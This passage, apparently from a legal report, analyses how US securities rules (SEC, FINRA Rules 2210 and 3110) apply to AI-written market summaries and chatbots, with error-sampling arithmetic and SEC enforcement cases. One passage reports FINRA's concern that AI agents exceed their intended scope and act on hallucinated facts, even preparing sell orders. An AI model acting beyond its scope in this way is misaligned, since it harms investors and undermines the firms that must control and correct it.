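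A company that runs a general chatbot could also argue that its business is supplying software, not advising people about securities, since people use the same product to ask about recipes and shares. The SEC could answer that the definition of an investment adviser does not require advice to be a firm's only business, and that a paid subscription is compensation. Both arguments are reasonable, but the SEC's looks stronger if the company advertises the chatbot for investing.

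### Can a false summary be a genuine publication?

One could argue that a publication full of invented facts is not genuine. When the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to Lowe's newsletters, it remarked that nobody had suggested they contained "any false or misleading information". In *Lingley*, Marrero gave the same point as one of his reasons for finding Seeking Alpha's publications bona fide. A plaintiff who could prove that a service's summaries were false would therefore have an argument that neither court has rejected.

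The better argument is that an error in a summary does not by itself cause a publisher to lose the exclusion. In *Lowe*, "genuine" separates disinterested commentary from promotion and from personal advice presented as a newspaper. A model that misreads a revenue figure is doing neither of those things. The Court mentioned false information only after concluding that the newsletters met the definition, so the remark reads more like an extra reason than a separate requirement. If publishers lost the exclusion with each error, a newspaper could become an unregistered investment adviser by misprinting a share price. The Court read the Act broadly to avoid that kind of control over the press. Bloomberg had to correct dozens of AI summaries in early 2025, and it would be strange to conclude that it had stopped being a genuine news publisher.

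The answer could change if the falsehoods were deliberate or served the publisher's own interests. A site that generated optimistic summaries of shares it owned would resemble the touts that Congress had in mind. The case is harder for a service that kept selling summaries as reliable after learning that a large share were false. Its commentary might still be disinterested, but a court could doubt that it contained any real analysis.

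Readers have some protection even if the exclusion applies. The National Law Review article warns that false content may expose an excluded publisher to liability under the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions. That is hard to reconcile with *Amah*, in which the appeals court wrote that only an investment adviser can be liable under the Act. The general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, is a more likely basis for liability, and the SEC had already used it successfully against a newsletter publisher by the time of *Lowe*.

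The court in *Amah* said the SEC may show the recklessness that rule requires by showing that a defendant knew facts, or had access to information, suggesting that its public statements were inaccurate. A publisher would therefore have a weak defense if its own detector had flagged the invented forecast cut and it published the summary anyway.

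## How FINRA expects brokers to supervise AI-written text

A broker is responsible for the content of its AI market summaries, even when they contain no recommendations. This responsibility comes mostly from FINRA Rule 2210, on communications with the public, and Rule 3110, on supervision. Neither rule mentions language models, but since 2024 FINRA has published guidance on how both apply to them.

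### What a summary may not contain

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires everything brokers tell investors to be fair and balanced and to give investors a sound basis for evaluating the facts. Brokers may not make "any false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim", regardless of what they knew. The rule separately forbids them to distribute a communication that they know, or have reason to know, contains an untrue statement of material fact.

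If a broker's model reports a fall in revenue and a forecast cut for the fictional company whose revenue rose 3% to $412 million, the broker has made a false statement, whether or not anyone at the firm noticed. If the model had instead repeated a reporter's mistake, the broker could argue that it had only distributed someone else's statement and had no reason to doubt it. That argument would be weaker if the company's own announcement was already in the broker's data feed.

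Rule 2210 also prohibits leaving out a material fact or qualification if the omission makes the text misleading. A summary could break the rule by dropping the word "probably" from an analyst's explanation of a price fall, even if every figure is correct. Linking to the original article would not help. In its FAQ on the rule, FINRA allows links that add information but not links that correct a statement that is false on its face.

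### Which summaries a person must approve first

Rule 2210 classifies written communications by audience. A broker makes a retail communication available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer, and an institutional communication goes only to institutions such as large funds and other brokers. A registered principal, a supervisor with a FINRA qualification, must approve each retail communication before the broker uses it. For the other two classes, the broker must have review procedures but does not need approval of every item in advance.

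Robinhood makes its stock digests available to all Gold members, so each one is a retail communication even if only ten people open it. But the rule waives advance approval for a retail communication that makes no financial or investment recommendation and does not "otherwise promote a product or service" of the broker. FINRA gives the example of commentary on how the overall market moved on a particular day.

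A digest about one company goes further than that example, but the better reading is that explaining why a share fell isn't promotional, whereas advertising the digests is. One could argue that every digest promotes the service, because Robinhood sells digests as part of a membership. The broker must supervise even exempt text as it would correspondence.

The exemption no longer applies if the model adds a recommendation. A digest ending in "consider trimming" would probably need a principal's approval first, but customers may have read it before anyone notices the phrase.

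Research reports also need approval before retail customers see them. FINRA's Rule 2241 broadly defines a research report as an analysis of individual companies' shares, or of an industry, with enough information to base an investment decision on. Robinhood discloses that its digests lack the information needed for an investment decision. This wording closely follows the rule's definition, and Robinhood's lawyers probably had the rule in mind. A longer summary that analyzed a company's accounts and prospects would be harder to keep outside the definition.

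A portfolio digest or chatbot answer may go to only one customer, which would make it correspondence. It would then need no advance approval even if it recommended a trade, although Regulation Best Interest would apply. FINRA says in question B.4 of its published answers that chatbot messages can fall into any of the three classes, depending on their nature and number of recipients. It does not explain how to count recipients when a model gives 30 customers nearly identical answers.

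### Supervision and records

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every broker to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. The broker must put its procedures in writing and make registered principals responsible for each type of business, but the broker keeps final responsibility.

Rule 3110 requires supervision to be "reasonably designed", so a broker with good controls could publish a false summary without breaking the rule. Having no controls could break it even before any false summary appeared. FINRA would probably take a single wrong figure less seriously if the broker could show that it had tested the system and acted quickly on the error.

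Much of the rule concerns the supervision of people, so in practice a broker has to supervise the employees who choose the model's sources, write its instructions and decide when to release a new version. The rule generally prohibits supervisors from overseeing their own work or reporting to someone they supervise, so the manager who runs the digest product would be a poor choice to judge its accuracy. Brokers must also record and respond to written complaints, which can reveal errors that automatic checks missed.

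Under Rule 2210, the broker must keep a copy of each retail communication, the dates of its first and last use, and the name of the principal who approved it. The SEC's record-keeping rule requires brokers to keep these records for three years. If no principal approved the text in advance, the record must name the person who prepared or distributed it. When a language model writes the digest, the broker would presumably name an employee responsible for the system.

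A digest can change several times an hour, so the broker would also need exact times to establish which version a customer read. Plyler (2025) points out in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms’ use of GenAI* that chat answers need records too.

### FINRA's guidance on generative AI

FINRA addressed AI-written communications directly in May 2024, when it published answers to two questions, B.4 and D.8. In D.8, FINRA confirms that a firm is responsible for everything it sends to investors, whether a person or a model wrote it.

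FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (June 2024) creates no new requirements, but it clarifies that existing rules also cover technology from outside suppliers, including AI features built into other products. A broker that buys its summaries from a vendor therefore cannot leave compliance to the vendor. FINRA also tells brokers to evaluate generative AI tools before deploying them. If a broker uses such a tool for supervision, its policies should address the tool's reliability and accuracy. This would apply to a language model that checks summaries for hallucinations.

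FINRA released its 2026 oversight report on December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the report's new section on generative AI, FINRA defined hallucination broadly, ranked summarization as its members' top use of the technology, and warned that outdated training data can skew a model's output.

The section lists measures that firms "may want to consider", and FINRA describes the whole report as a "resource or library of information for firms". The table compares these suggestions with the binding rules.

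| Subject | What the rules require | What FINRA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No false or misleading statements | Test the model's accuracy, reliability, integrity and privacy |
| Supervision | A reasonably designed system with written procedures | A formal approval process that includes business and technology experts |
| Records | Copies of communications with customers | Logs of prompts and outputs, and of which model version was in use and when |
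| Human review | A principal's advance approval of retail communications, unless an exception applies | People who validate outputs and regularly check them for errors and bias |

Ignoring one of FINRA's suggestions does not in itself break a rule, but a broker that had never tested its model would have difficulty showing that its supervisory system was reasonably designed. The required copy of a false summary proves that the error occurred. The suggested logs also record the prompt and the model version, which help staff find out why it occurred and identify other summaries with the same fault.

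FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. According to Almazora, the report singles out AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, because they can exceed their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors. For example, an agent could read about a hallucinated cut to a company's forecast, lower its estimate of the company's value, and prepare an order to sell.

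FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut the agents down, and no access to trading systems. If FINRA means the last safeguard to cover agents used by customers as well as employees, it conflicts with the purpose of Robinhood's trading agents.

Neither the 2024 notice nor the generative AI section of the 2026 report cites a disciplinary case over AI-written text. Brokers have FINRA's general standards, but neither source gives an example of a summary system that FINRA found inadequate.

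### Reviewing text that changes every five minutes

Robinhood updates its digests as often as every five minutes, so one stock could have 78 digests in a normal American trading day of six and a half hours. If a broker published 100,000 summaries a day, reviewing each for one minute would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 people working eight hours each. Reviewers who also opened the source documents would need much longer, and the news could be out of date before they approved the summary.

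Principals also approve ordinary communications that do not fully comply with FINRA's rules, so their approval is not strong evidence of compliance. A principal must approve a communication before the broker files it with FINRA. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025 staff reviewed about 177,000 required filings and found that 10% of those filed after first use, and 24% of those filed before it, did not fully comply. These violations include technical ones, and most of the filings concerned investment funds, so the percentages are not error rates for news summaries.

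A principal could approve the system instead of each summary. The principal would review the sources, instructions, tests and automatic checks, and decide which companies and topics the system may cover. Rule 2210 already allows something similar for filing. A broker that has filed a template need not refile it when updating the statistics or adding a non-predictive description of market events.

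A template is easier to approve than a language model's output because most of its wording stays the same. A model writes new sentences each time, and changing the model can change the errors even if the instructions stay the same. A principal's approval should therefore apply to a particular version and lapse when the model, the sources or the instructions change significantly. Approving a version also cannot replace advance approval of individual communications where Rule 2210 requires it, since the rule refers to "each" retail communication.

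**Sampling** means checking some summaries after publication. If staff check 300 random summaries and find no errors, the broker can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 summaries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Sampling is good at revealing changes in the error rate. If a new model version raised the rate from 1% to 5%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from three to 15. But sampling protects few readers directly. At a 1% rate, the broker would publish 1,000 faulty summaries a day, and the sample would contain about three of them. The broker could also take extra samples of summaries where errors are more likely or more harmful, such as those about breaking news or little-known companies. It should calculate the overall error rate from the random sample alone, since the extra samples would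 distort it.

**Automatic blocking** is the only one of these methods that checks every summary before customers see it. Plain code can reject a figure that does not match the company's filing, or hold back a summary when two sources disagree. It can also block phrases such as "consider trimming", which helps keep a digest within the exemption from advance approval. Language-model detectors can look for invented causes, but they miss many, and the broker has to test the detector as well as the model that writes the text.

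These methods work best together. A sensible system would block summaries that fail a check, show the customer a plain list of figures instead, and have people sample what was published. If they find an error, staff can search the logs for similar ones, correct them and tell the customers who saw them. This approach would fit the present rules fairly well for text that needs no advance approval, because FINRA's guidance on correspondence requires staff training and follow-up, but not review of every message before the broker sends it.

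### FINRA's proposal to end universal advance approval

FINRA proposed in July 2026 to let brokers decide which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated text. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) calls the proposal one of the most significant efforts to modernize these rules in over a decade. Robinhood and many other firms and organizations wrote to FINRA in 2025 during its wider review of the rules.

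Brokers would have to base their decisions on risk. The factors include whether the text recommends an investment, whether it appears tailored to an individual, how complex the product is, and whether earlier communications caused problems. Retail research reports would still need advance approval.

This would be an improvement for AI summaries because a broker would consider how personal a text is as well as how many people receive it. A factual digest about a large company could go out after automatic checks, but a general tip sent to thousands of customers or a suggested list of shares for customers nearing retirement could still need a principal's approval.

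FINRA does not expect a material loss of investor protection, because the ban on false and misleading statements would not change and brokers would remain fully responsible. But enforcing that ban later does not help a customer who has already sold because of a false statement. In the same notice, FINRA proposes to let brokers publish certain fund comparisons before filing them, and acknowledges that investors may then act on false information before anyone corrects it. It considers this risk low, partly because its staff review such filings in an average of 15 business days. A review that slow would not protect customers who act on a digest within minutes.

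FINRA also asked how brokers should supervise and keep records of short-lived automatic messages that are "primarily factual in nature". Its examples include account balances, order updates and price alerts that customers set up themselves. An AI market summary is also automatic, but it offers a reason for a price move, which is much harder to verify than an account balance, so any relief for balance notices should not automatically extend to these summaries.

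FINRA accepted comments until September 11, 2026. A final rule change would also need the SEC's approval.

### When a model writes a projection

Rule 2210 has long prohibited brokers from predicting how an investment will perform, with exceptions for mathematical illustrations, certain investment analysis tools and price targets in research reports. Sidley's *FINRA Proposes to Permit Projected Performance and Targeted Returns in Member Communications* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in February 2026 to add another exception. The SEC approved it in October.

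The amendment lets brokers present projected performance or a targeted return for a security, portfolio or strategy. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) describes three conditions. Brokers must have policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to its audience's likely finances and goals. They must give that audience enough information to understand the projection's assumptions, risks and limitations. They must also keep records of the projection's source, a condition that FINRA (2026) added in June.

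The exception generally does not cover communications to a mass audience, so a broker that shows the same digest to every customer cannot rely on it. Such a digest would break the rule if it predicted that a share would return 12% over the next year, even if the prediction came true.

In guidance on private share offerings, FINRA permits reasonable forecasts of a company's sales and other operating figures, so a digest should be able to report that a company expects $1.7 billion in revenue. If a model turned that forecast into a prediction about the share price, the result would be a prohibited projection.

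It is less clear how the rules apply to analysts' price targets. The existing exception covers a target in a research report that explains the valuation method and the risks. A digest that repeated only the number would omit the explanations that make the target permissible.

FINRA expects projections to go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, so a broker would have to establish whether a customer qualifies before its chat assistant gives one. The SEC has a similar rule for investment advisers, and in 2024 it fined five advisory firms that had advertised hypothetical performance without adopting the required policies on audience.

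Even when the audience is suitable, a model can produce a return without calculating it and then write plausible assumptions to go with it. Suppose a share costs $50, and a projection assumes that in three years the company will earn $4 per share and investors will pay 15 times earnings. The projected price is $60, a return of about 6.3% a year before dividends. If investors paid 18 times earnings, the price would be $72 and the return about 12.9% a year. If a model printed 12.9% beside the assumption of 15 times earnings, readers would think the return depended on a more cautious assumption than it does.

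The safest design is for ordinary code to calculate the return from recorded assumptions and for the model only to describe the result. Software can then check that the figures in the text match the calculation. Someone at the broker still has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, such as whether 15 or 18 times earnings is realistic for the company.

Before the SEC approved the amendment, FINRA dropped an explicit requirement that projections have a reasonable basis, but its general standards still require a sound basis for evaluating the facts. Almazora reports that when a projection comes from a third party, such as a fund company, brokers will have to evaluate the source and assess whether the available information supports the projection, but will not generally have to verify every assumption. A broker could not make these checks if its only record of the source was a log showing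 that a language model had produced the number.

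## The SEC's robo-adviser guidance and its cases on false claims

The SEC, rather than FINRA, regulates investment advisers, and it has issued no guidance specifically on AI market summaries. The closest is a 2017 guidance update on robo-advisers from the staff of its Division of Investment Management. A typical robo-adviser asks new clients some questions, invests their money in a mix of funds and adjusts the mix automatically. When it announced the guidance, the SEC (2017) noted that clients often have little contact with a person.

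### The 2017 guidance

SEC staff made suggestions on disclosure, suitability and compliance programs, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo Advisers Disclosure Suitability and Compliance Obligations*. The suggestions are not binding, but robo-advisers must still meet the Advisers Act duties behind them.

On **disclosure**, the staff suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what it does, what it assumes and what its limits are. For example, an algorithm might trade more often than a client expects, or ignore market conditions. The staff also suggested disclosing when the firm would override the algorithm, whether another company developed or owns it, and how closely people watch individual accounts. They wanted clients to see the most important points before signing up.

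Suitability depends heavily on the questionnaire, because a client may never speak to a person who could ask a follow-up question. The staff asked firms to consider whether their questions were clear and gathered enough information, and whether the software caught contradictions. If a client says she can't accept any losses and then asks for the most aggressive portfolio, the software could alert her or send her answers to an employee. JD Supra's *SEC Issues Guidance to Robo-Advisers* explains that a firm should justify its recommendation if clients can choose a different portfolio.

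For compliance, the staff suggested written procedures for testing the code before release and periodically afterwards, and for confirming that it performs as the firm claims. The staff also suggested that firms tell clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and oversee any outside company that supplies the software.

### What examiners found in 2021

The SEC later examined a group of robo-advisers to learn how they worked and whether they met their fiduciary duties, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). The SEC published the results in November 2021. *The SEC Declares “You All Fail”* (2021), by the law firm BCLP, reports that almost every firm examined received a deficiency letter, which lists problems to fix but is not a penalty.

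The problems fell into the same areas as the guidance. Many firms had not tested whether their platforms' advice matched clients' objectives, and some based advice on only a few answers. Mondaq's *SEC Observes Compliance Deficiencies in Digital Investment Advisory Services* adds that firms lacked adequate procedures for deciding whether advice was in each client's best interest. More than half had advertising problems, including vague or unsubstantiated claims. According to National Law Review, examiners' recommendations included periodic testing to ensure that advisory software worked as expected.

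Deficiency letters are common after SEC examinations, so the number of letters is weak evidence that robo-advisers were worse than other advisers. The lack of testing is more troubling, because four years after the guidance, firms were failing to test software that was much easier to test than a language model.

### Four firms whose products did not match their descriptions

The SEC has brought several cases against advisers that described their software inaccurately. The four firms in the table settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

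| Firm | What it told clients or the public | What the SEC found | Main provisions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | It monitored accounts for wash sales | It did not, and at least 31% of enrolled accounts had them | Antifraud, advertising and compliance | $250,000 |
| Betterment (2023) | Its software scanned accounts daily for tax losses | For a time it scanned every other day, and coding errors blocked some savings | Antifraud, compliance and record-keeping | $9 million |
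| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | Antifraud and the Marketing Rule | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | Antifraud and the Marketing Rule | $175,000 |

The first two cases concern tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells an investment that has fallen in value so the client can deduct the loss from taxable gains. A client who pays 15% tax on gains saves $150 by harvesting a $1,000 loss. But US law disallows the deduction for a wash sale, in which the client buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale.

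Wealthfront's case is the closest of the four to an AI market summary because the firm claimed to be running a check that it was not. Its tax service did harvest losses, but for more than three years the firm falsely told clients that it was monitoring all their accounts for a problem. The SEC's order also covered paid referrals by bloggers and Wealthfront's reposting of clients' praise on Twitter.

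Betterment's description became inaccurate partly because its engineers changed how often the software scanned accounts and nobody updated the description. The firm also failed to disclose a programming constraint that affected some clients. Together with two coding errors, these problems affected more than 25,000 accounts between 2016 and 2019 and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 an account. The measurable harm may help explain why the penalty was 36 times Wealthfront's. The SEC has also brought more serious cases against advisers that knew of an error in a model and concealed it.

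Delphia claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" using client data such as spending and social media activity. The SEC found that the firm told examiners in 2021 that it was not using this data, but kept making similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" and a tax-loss harvesting service that it did not offer. It also claimed to be the first regulated AI adviser, but had no documents to support this when the SEC asked for them.

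Section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, the antifraud provision in all four cases, requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that any of these firms meant to deceive. Rule 10b-5, by contrast, requires intent or recklessness. An adviser that repeats an engineer's outdated description without checking it could therefore violate Section 206(2) unintentionally.

The false statements in these cases were about the products, and people wrote them. None of the orders involves a false statement that a language model generated for a client. If a model's summary included a forecast cut that never happened, the adviser could face a negligence claim for failing to test the model. It could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model carefully and that the error was rare, but not if it had advertised a test it never ran.

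### What "checked for accuracy" commits a firm to

The SEC's Marketing Rule forbids registered advisers from advertising a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it when the SEC asks. An adviser that says its AI market summaries are checked for accuracy therefore needs evidence for the claim as worded before publishing it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
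| "We check every summary" | Logs showing that the check ran on each version before publication |
| "We check summaries against their sources" | A test of how many unsupported claims the check misses |
| "We check summaries for accuracy" | Comparisons with company filings or market data, not just the source article |
| "99% of our summaries are accurate" | Human review of a large random sample, under a written definition of an error |

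A firm can easily make the third claim by mistake. Engineers may tell marketing that a detector checks each summary for factual consistency. If marketing changes this to "accuracy", the firm has promised that its summaries are true when it has tested only whether they match their sources. Robinhood says its guardrails verify "factual consistency", which avoids this mistake, although many customers will probably take the two terms to mean the same thing.

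Suppose a firm tests the fourth claim by checking 1,000 random summaries and finds errors in six. The measured error rate is 0.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 1.2%, so the firm could not be 95% confident that its claim was true. It could be if it found errors in four or fewer. The firm also has to state whether it is counting summaries or the individual claims in them, because the error rate per summary is usually much higher.

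A case from medicine shows how hard it can be to support a claim of a very low error rate. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and potentially deceptive. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but in a 2024 settlement it agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute per summary.

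The Marketing Rule applies only to advisers, but publishers and chatbot companies that make unsupported claims may still be liable under state consumer protection laws like the one used in the Texas case. FINRA bans brokers from making false or exaggerated claims.

Many firms buy their software from a vendor and would have to rely on the vendor's evidence. Randall (2026), in *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*, describes nine questions for vendors from DeepVest, which sells an AI platform to advisers. They include whether the vendor discloses an error rate anywhere, whether accuracy holds up in different market conditions, and whether the tool separates known facts from inferences and guesses. These are good questions, and an adviser should ask DeepVest the same ones. The company reports that general-purpose AI tools fell short on about 85% of real investment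 tasks, but it competes with those tools.

An accuracy claim also needs an expiry date and a person responsible for it. Betterment's statement about daily scans stopped being true when the software changed. A claim about summaries could go out of date even faster, because a vendor can replace the model without the deployer changing any code. After any such change, the deployer should withdraw the claim until it has new test results.

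### How well the guidance fits text

The disclosure section of the 2017 guidance applies to AI market summaries with few changes. An adviser could tell clients that a language model writes the text, which sources it uses, which company supplies it, and whether a person reads each summary before publication. Describing the model's limits is harder. A robo-adviser can state a rule such as "we rebalance when a holding is five percentage points away from its target", but nobody can say as briefly and exactly when a language model will invent a reason for a fall in a share price. The adviser would do better to report what tests have shown, for instance that figures are usually right but explanations of price moves are less reliable.

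Randall quotes a compliance lawyer, Leila Shaver, as saying the SEC had already stated that a person must review anything a firm creates with AI. That goes further than the 2017 guidance, in which the staff asked firms to explain how much people are involved, not to have someone review every output. Reviewing every output would be impractical for a service that publishes thousands of summaries a day.

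The suitability part of the guidance fits summaries less well. A summary sent to everyone involves no questionnaire, and it does not need one if it makes no recommendation. An adviser that sends summaries to its own clients has usually collected their details, but the summary software may not have access to those details.

A chatbot gathers information in whatever order the user offers it. A 67-year-old user might mention her $80,000 in savings and ask whether to sell a share, without saying that she needs $30,000 for a new roof next spring. A questionnaire would normally include a question about when she needs the money. The chatbot could ask too, and a firm could instruct it to give no advice until she has given her time horizon, debts and tolerance for risk. It could also point out contradictions in her answers, as SEC staff suggested in 2017. A chatbot may do this better than a fixed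 form, because it can ask what she meant, but the firm would still have to test whether it does so reliably.

Knowing the client does not protect her from false information about a company. If a model falsely tells her that the company cut its forecast, even a perfect client questionnaire would not reveal the error. The 2017 guidance focused mainly on software that might match a client with the wrong portfolio, and it did not discuss software that invents facts about an investment.

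Robo-advisers and language models differ most in how they can be tested. A questionnaire with eight questions and four possible answers to each has 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations of answers. A robo-adviser's engineers can run every combination through the software and compare the resulting portfolios with the intended ones. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, they need to run each combination only once, and they can repeat the whole test after each change.

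No firm can list every news story that a model might summarize. The model can also summarize the same story differently each time, so an error may appear in only some versions. If a model misstates a particular story 2% of the time, a single test has a 98% chance of missing the error. A firm would need to run the test about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The firm can reduce this variation by changing the model's settings, but that does not help with stories the model has not yet processed.

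A test therefore has to compare claims rather than wording. Reviewers can list the facts in a story and check whether each summary states them correctly, leaves out something important or adds claims the story doesn't make. This produces an error rate with a margin of uncertainty, whereas a robo-adviser's test usually gives a pass or a fail. The guidance was meant to have firms confirm that software performs as they say it does, and an error rate still serves that purpose, so long as an adviser doesn't promise clients more than a statistical test can establish.

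Errors in a summary can be easier to catch than errors in portfolio software. Anyone can compare a summary's revenue figure with the company's announcement, whereas Betterment's clients could hardly have noticed a tax loss that the software failed to harvest. Software can also check the revenue figure against the company's filing, because companies already attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their financial statements. Alois (2026) reported in *SEC And AI* that the SEC had scheduled a roundtable on AI and machine-readable data for November 9, 2026.

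### A withdrawn proposal and advice not to wait

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use when they interact with investors. It would have covered any algorithm or model that predicts, guides or directs investment-related behavior. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to cover some spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

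The rule would not have set a standard of accuracy, since a model can invent a fact without favoring the firm. But it could have covered a problem that existing rules handle poorly. Suppose a broker tests two styles of summary and finds that customers who read the more dramatic one trade 3% more often. If the broker earns money from each trade, it has a reason to choose that style even if both are accurate. Regulation Best Interest covers this conflict only if the summary is a recommendation. Otherwise the broker mainly has to ensure that the text is fair, balanced and not misleading, which a dramatic summary can be.

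Since the withdrawal, the SEC's staff have encouraged firms to experiment. Brian Daly, director of the Division of Investment Management, made AI one of his four priorities in December 2025 and told lawyers that "this is the Commission that you have been waiting for", according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* (2025). In January he said advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but not to replace human judgment, Bloomberg Law reported in *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

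Daly's speech to fund companies on February 3, 2026 is the most relevant to AI market summaries. He imagined a retail investor asking a fund's or adviser's AI agent questions instead of reading a 200-page document (Mutual Fund Directors Forum, *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI*, 2026). He acknowledged that fear of liability was slowing the use of AI but thought the problem "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick, *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications*, 2026).

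An agent of this kind should be easier to make accurate than a summary of why a share fell. Its source, the fund's own document, is also the legally authoritative statement of the fund's terms, so an answer about fees that matches the document will normally be true. If the document gives an annual fee of 0.75% and the agent says 0.57%, ordinary code can catch the mistake. The agent could still mislead by leaving out a risk the investor did not know to ask about.

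The law on such a mistake is less clear. According to the consultancy Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026), Daly left open whether AI tools could count as marketing or investment advice, whether they might require registration, and who would be responsible for false information. He invited firms to propose pilot programs or ask for no-action relief, in which SEC staff say they would not recommend enforcement over a particular plan. Either could help a careful firm test an agent, but no-action relief does not prevent investors from suing.

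In October 2026, the division's director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), an article on a website of AI guides for professionals. This advice is sensible for claims of accuracy, because the law on false advertising is already clear and the four cases show how the SEC applies it. It is less helpful on how accurate a summary has to be, because advisers can only guess what error rate the SEC would consider negligent. Cautious advisers may decide not to offer summaries at all.

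The SEC's examination priorities for the fiscal year that began that month included "super intelligence," the term federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order in September (SEC, 2026). Randall writes that examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their existing duties, and that the priorities create no new rules.

It is uncertain how much attention examiners will pay to claims about accuracy. The 2027 priorities put more weight on threats such as deepfakes, while the previous year's emphasized what firms said about their use of AI, according to the law firm MoFo, which Hunter (2026) cites in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*. But Nicodemus (2026) suggested in *By creating a new AI and exams position* that a new SEC post could lead to more enforcement of the Marketing Rule. Examiners also plan to use AI, and Randall notes that such tools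 can find inconsistencies in firms' disclosures. Software could quickly find a mismatch between a website that promises accuracy checks and a compliance manual that never mentions them.

Advisers seem to be responding, though unevenly. Randall reports that about 72% of firms in a 2026 industry survey had increased their compliance testing of AI. But Shaw (2026) found in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few had adopted clear policies on human oversight. A firm that tests more but lacks such a policy may have nobody responsible for acting on the results.

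## Three cases about known errors in investment models

Three SEC settlements with investment managers are the best indication of what American law requires of a firm once it knows that its model is wrong. The SEC found that AXA Rosenberg hid a coding error, that Transamerica and its affiliate Aegon sold faulty models without checking them properly, and that Two Sigma left known weaknesses in its controls unaddressed for years. The firms neither admitted nor denied these findings, and no court ruled on them. None of the models wrote text for investors.

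### AXA Rosenberg hid a scaling error

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a model that chose investments with little human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimizer, weighed those risks against ratings of individual companies to recommend a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) traces the model's error to April 2007, when two programmers connected a new version of the risk software to the optimizer.

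Some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, and the programmers' code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 12% might arrive as 0.12 and be treated as 0.12%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimizer therefore gave little weight to risks such as holding too much of one industry. Nobody independently checked the code, and simulations before the release did not reveal the error.

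An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with a newer version, and urged colleagues to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told them to keep quiet and not fix it yet, according to the SEC (2011). The firm corrected its American portfolios in September and the rest by early November, but some members of the committee that approved the change did not know it corrected an error. In October, Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model.

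Meanwhile, clients were complaining about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries. The firm blamed market volatility, and in August 2009 it told one client that the risk controls were working, although they were disabled. An employee told the chief executive in late November. The firm told SEC examiners on March 31, 2010, the day they arrived for an inspection, and its clients on April 15, more than nine months after the discovery.

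The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $216.8 million. AXA Rosenberg repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty. Financial Planning's *Barr Rosenberg Charged with Fraud in Risk Model Case* reports that Barr Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The firm also agreed to pay $65 million to settle an investors' lawsuit. Its assets fell from about $70 billion to $29 billion in 18 months, partly because clients left over the error (Insurance Journal, 2011).

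The SEC applied the antifraud provisions of the Advisers Act and the Securities Act of 1933, which covers statements made when offering or selling securities. It also found the firm's compliance procedures inadequate because they did not address the risks of writing and testing the code. It criticized the firm for making only "rudimentary and limited analyses" of how much damage the error might have done.

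### Transamerica and Aegon sold unchecked models

From 2011 to 2015, several Transamerica companies sold funds and investment strategies that an affiliate, Aegon USA Investment Management, ran with its own models. The companies advertised "emotionless" decisions. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018), one analyst built the models, a recent MBA graduate with no experience managing portfolios and no formal training in financial modeling.

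In the fall of 2011, internal auditors warned Aegon's managers that the firm had no formal controls to ensure that its models worked, and that errors could go undetected. The managers estimated that they could fix this by March 31, 2012, but they adopted no written policy on testing models until July 2013, and launched more funds in the meantime. Before one launch, a risk employee objected that the firm was putting "the cart before the horse". Within three days of that launch, a limited review found that the model's allocations did not add up to 100%.

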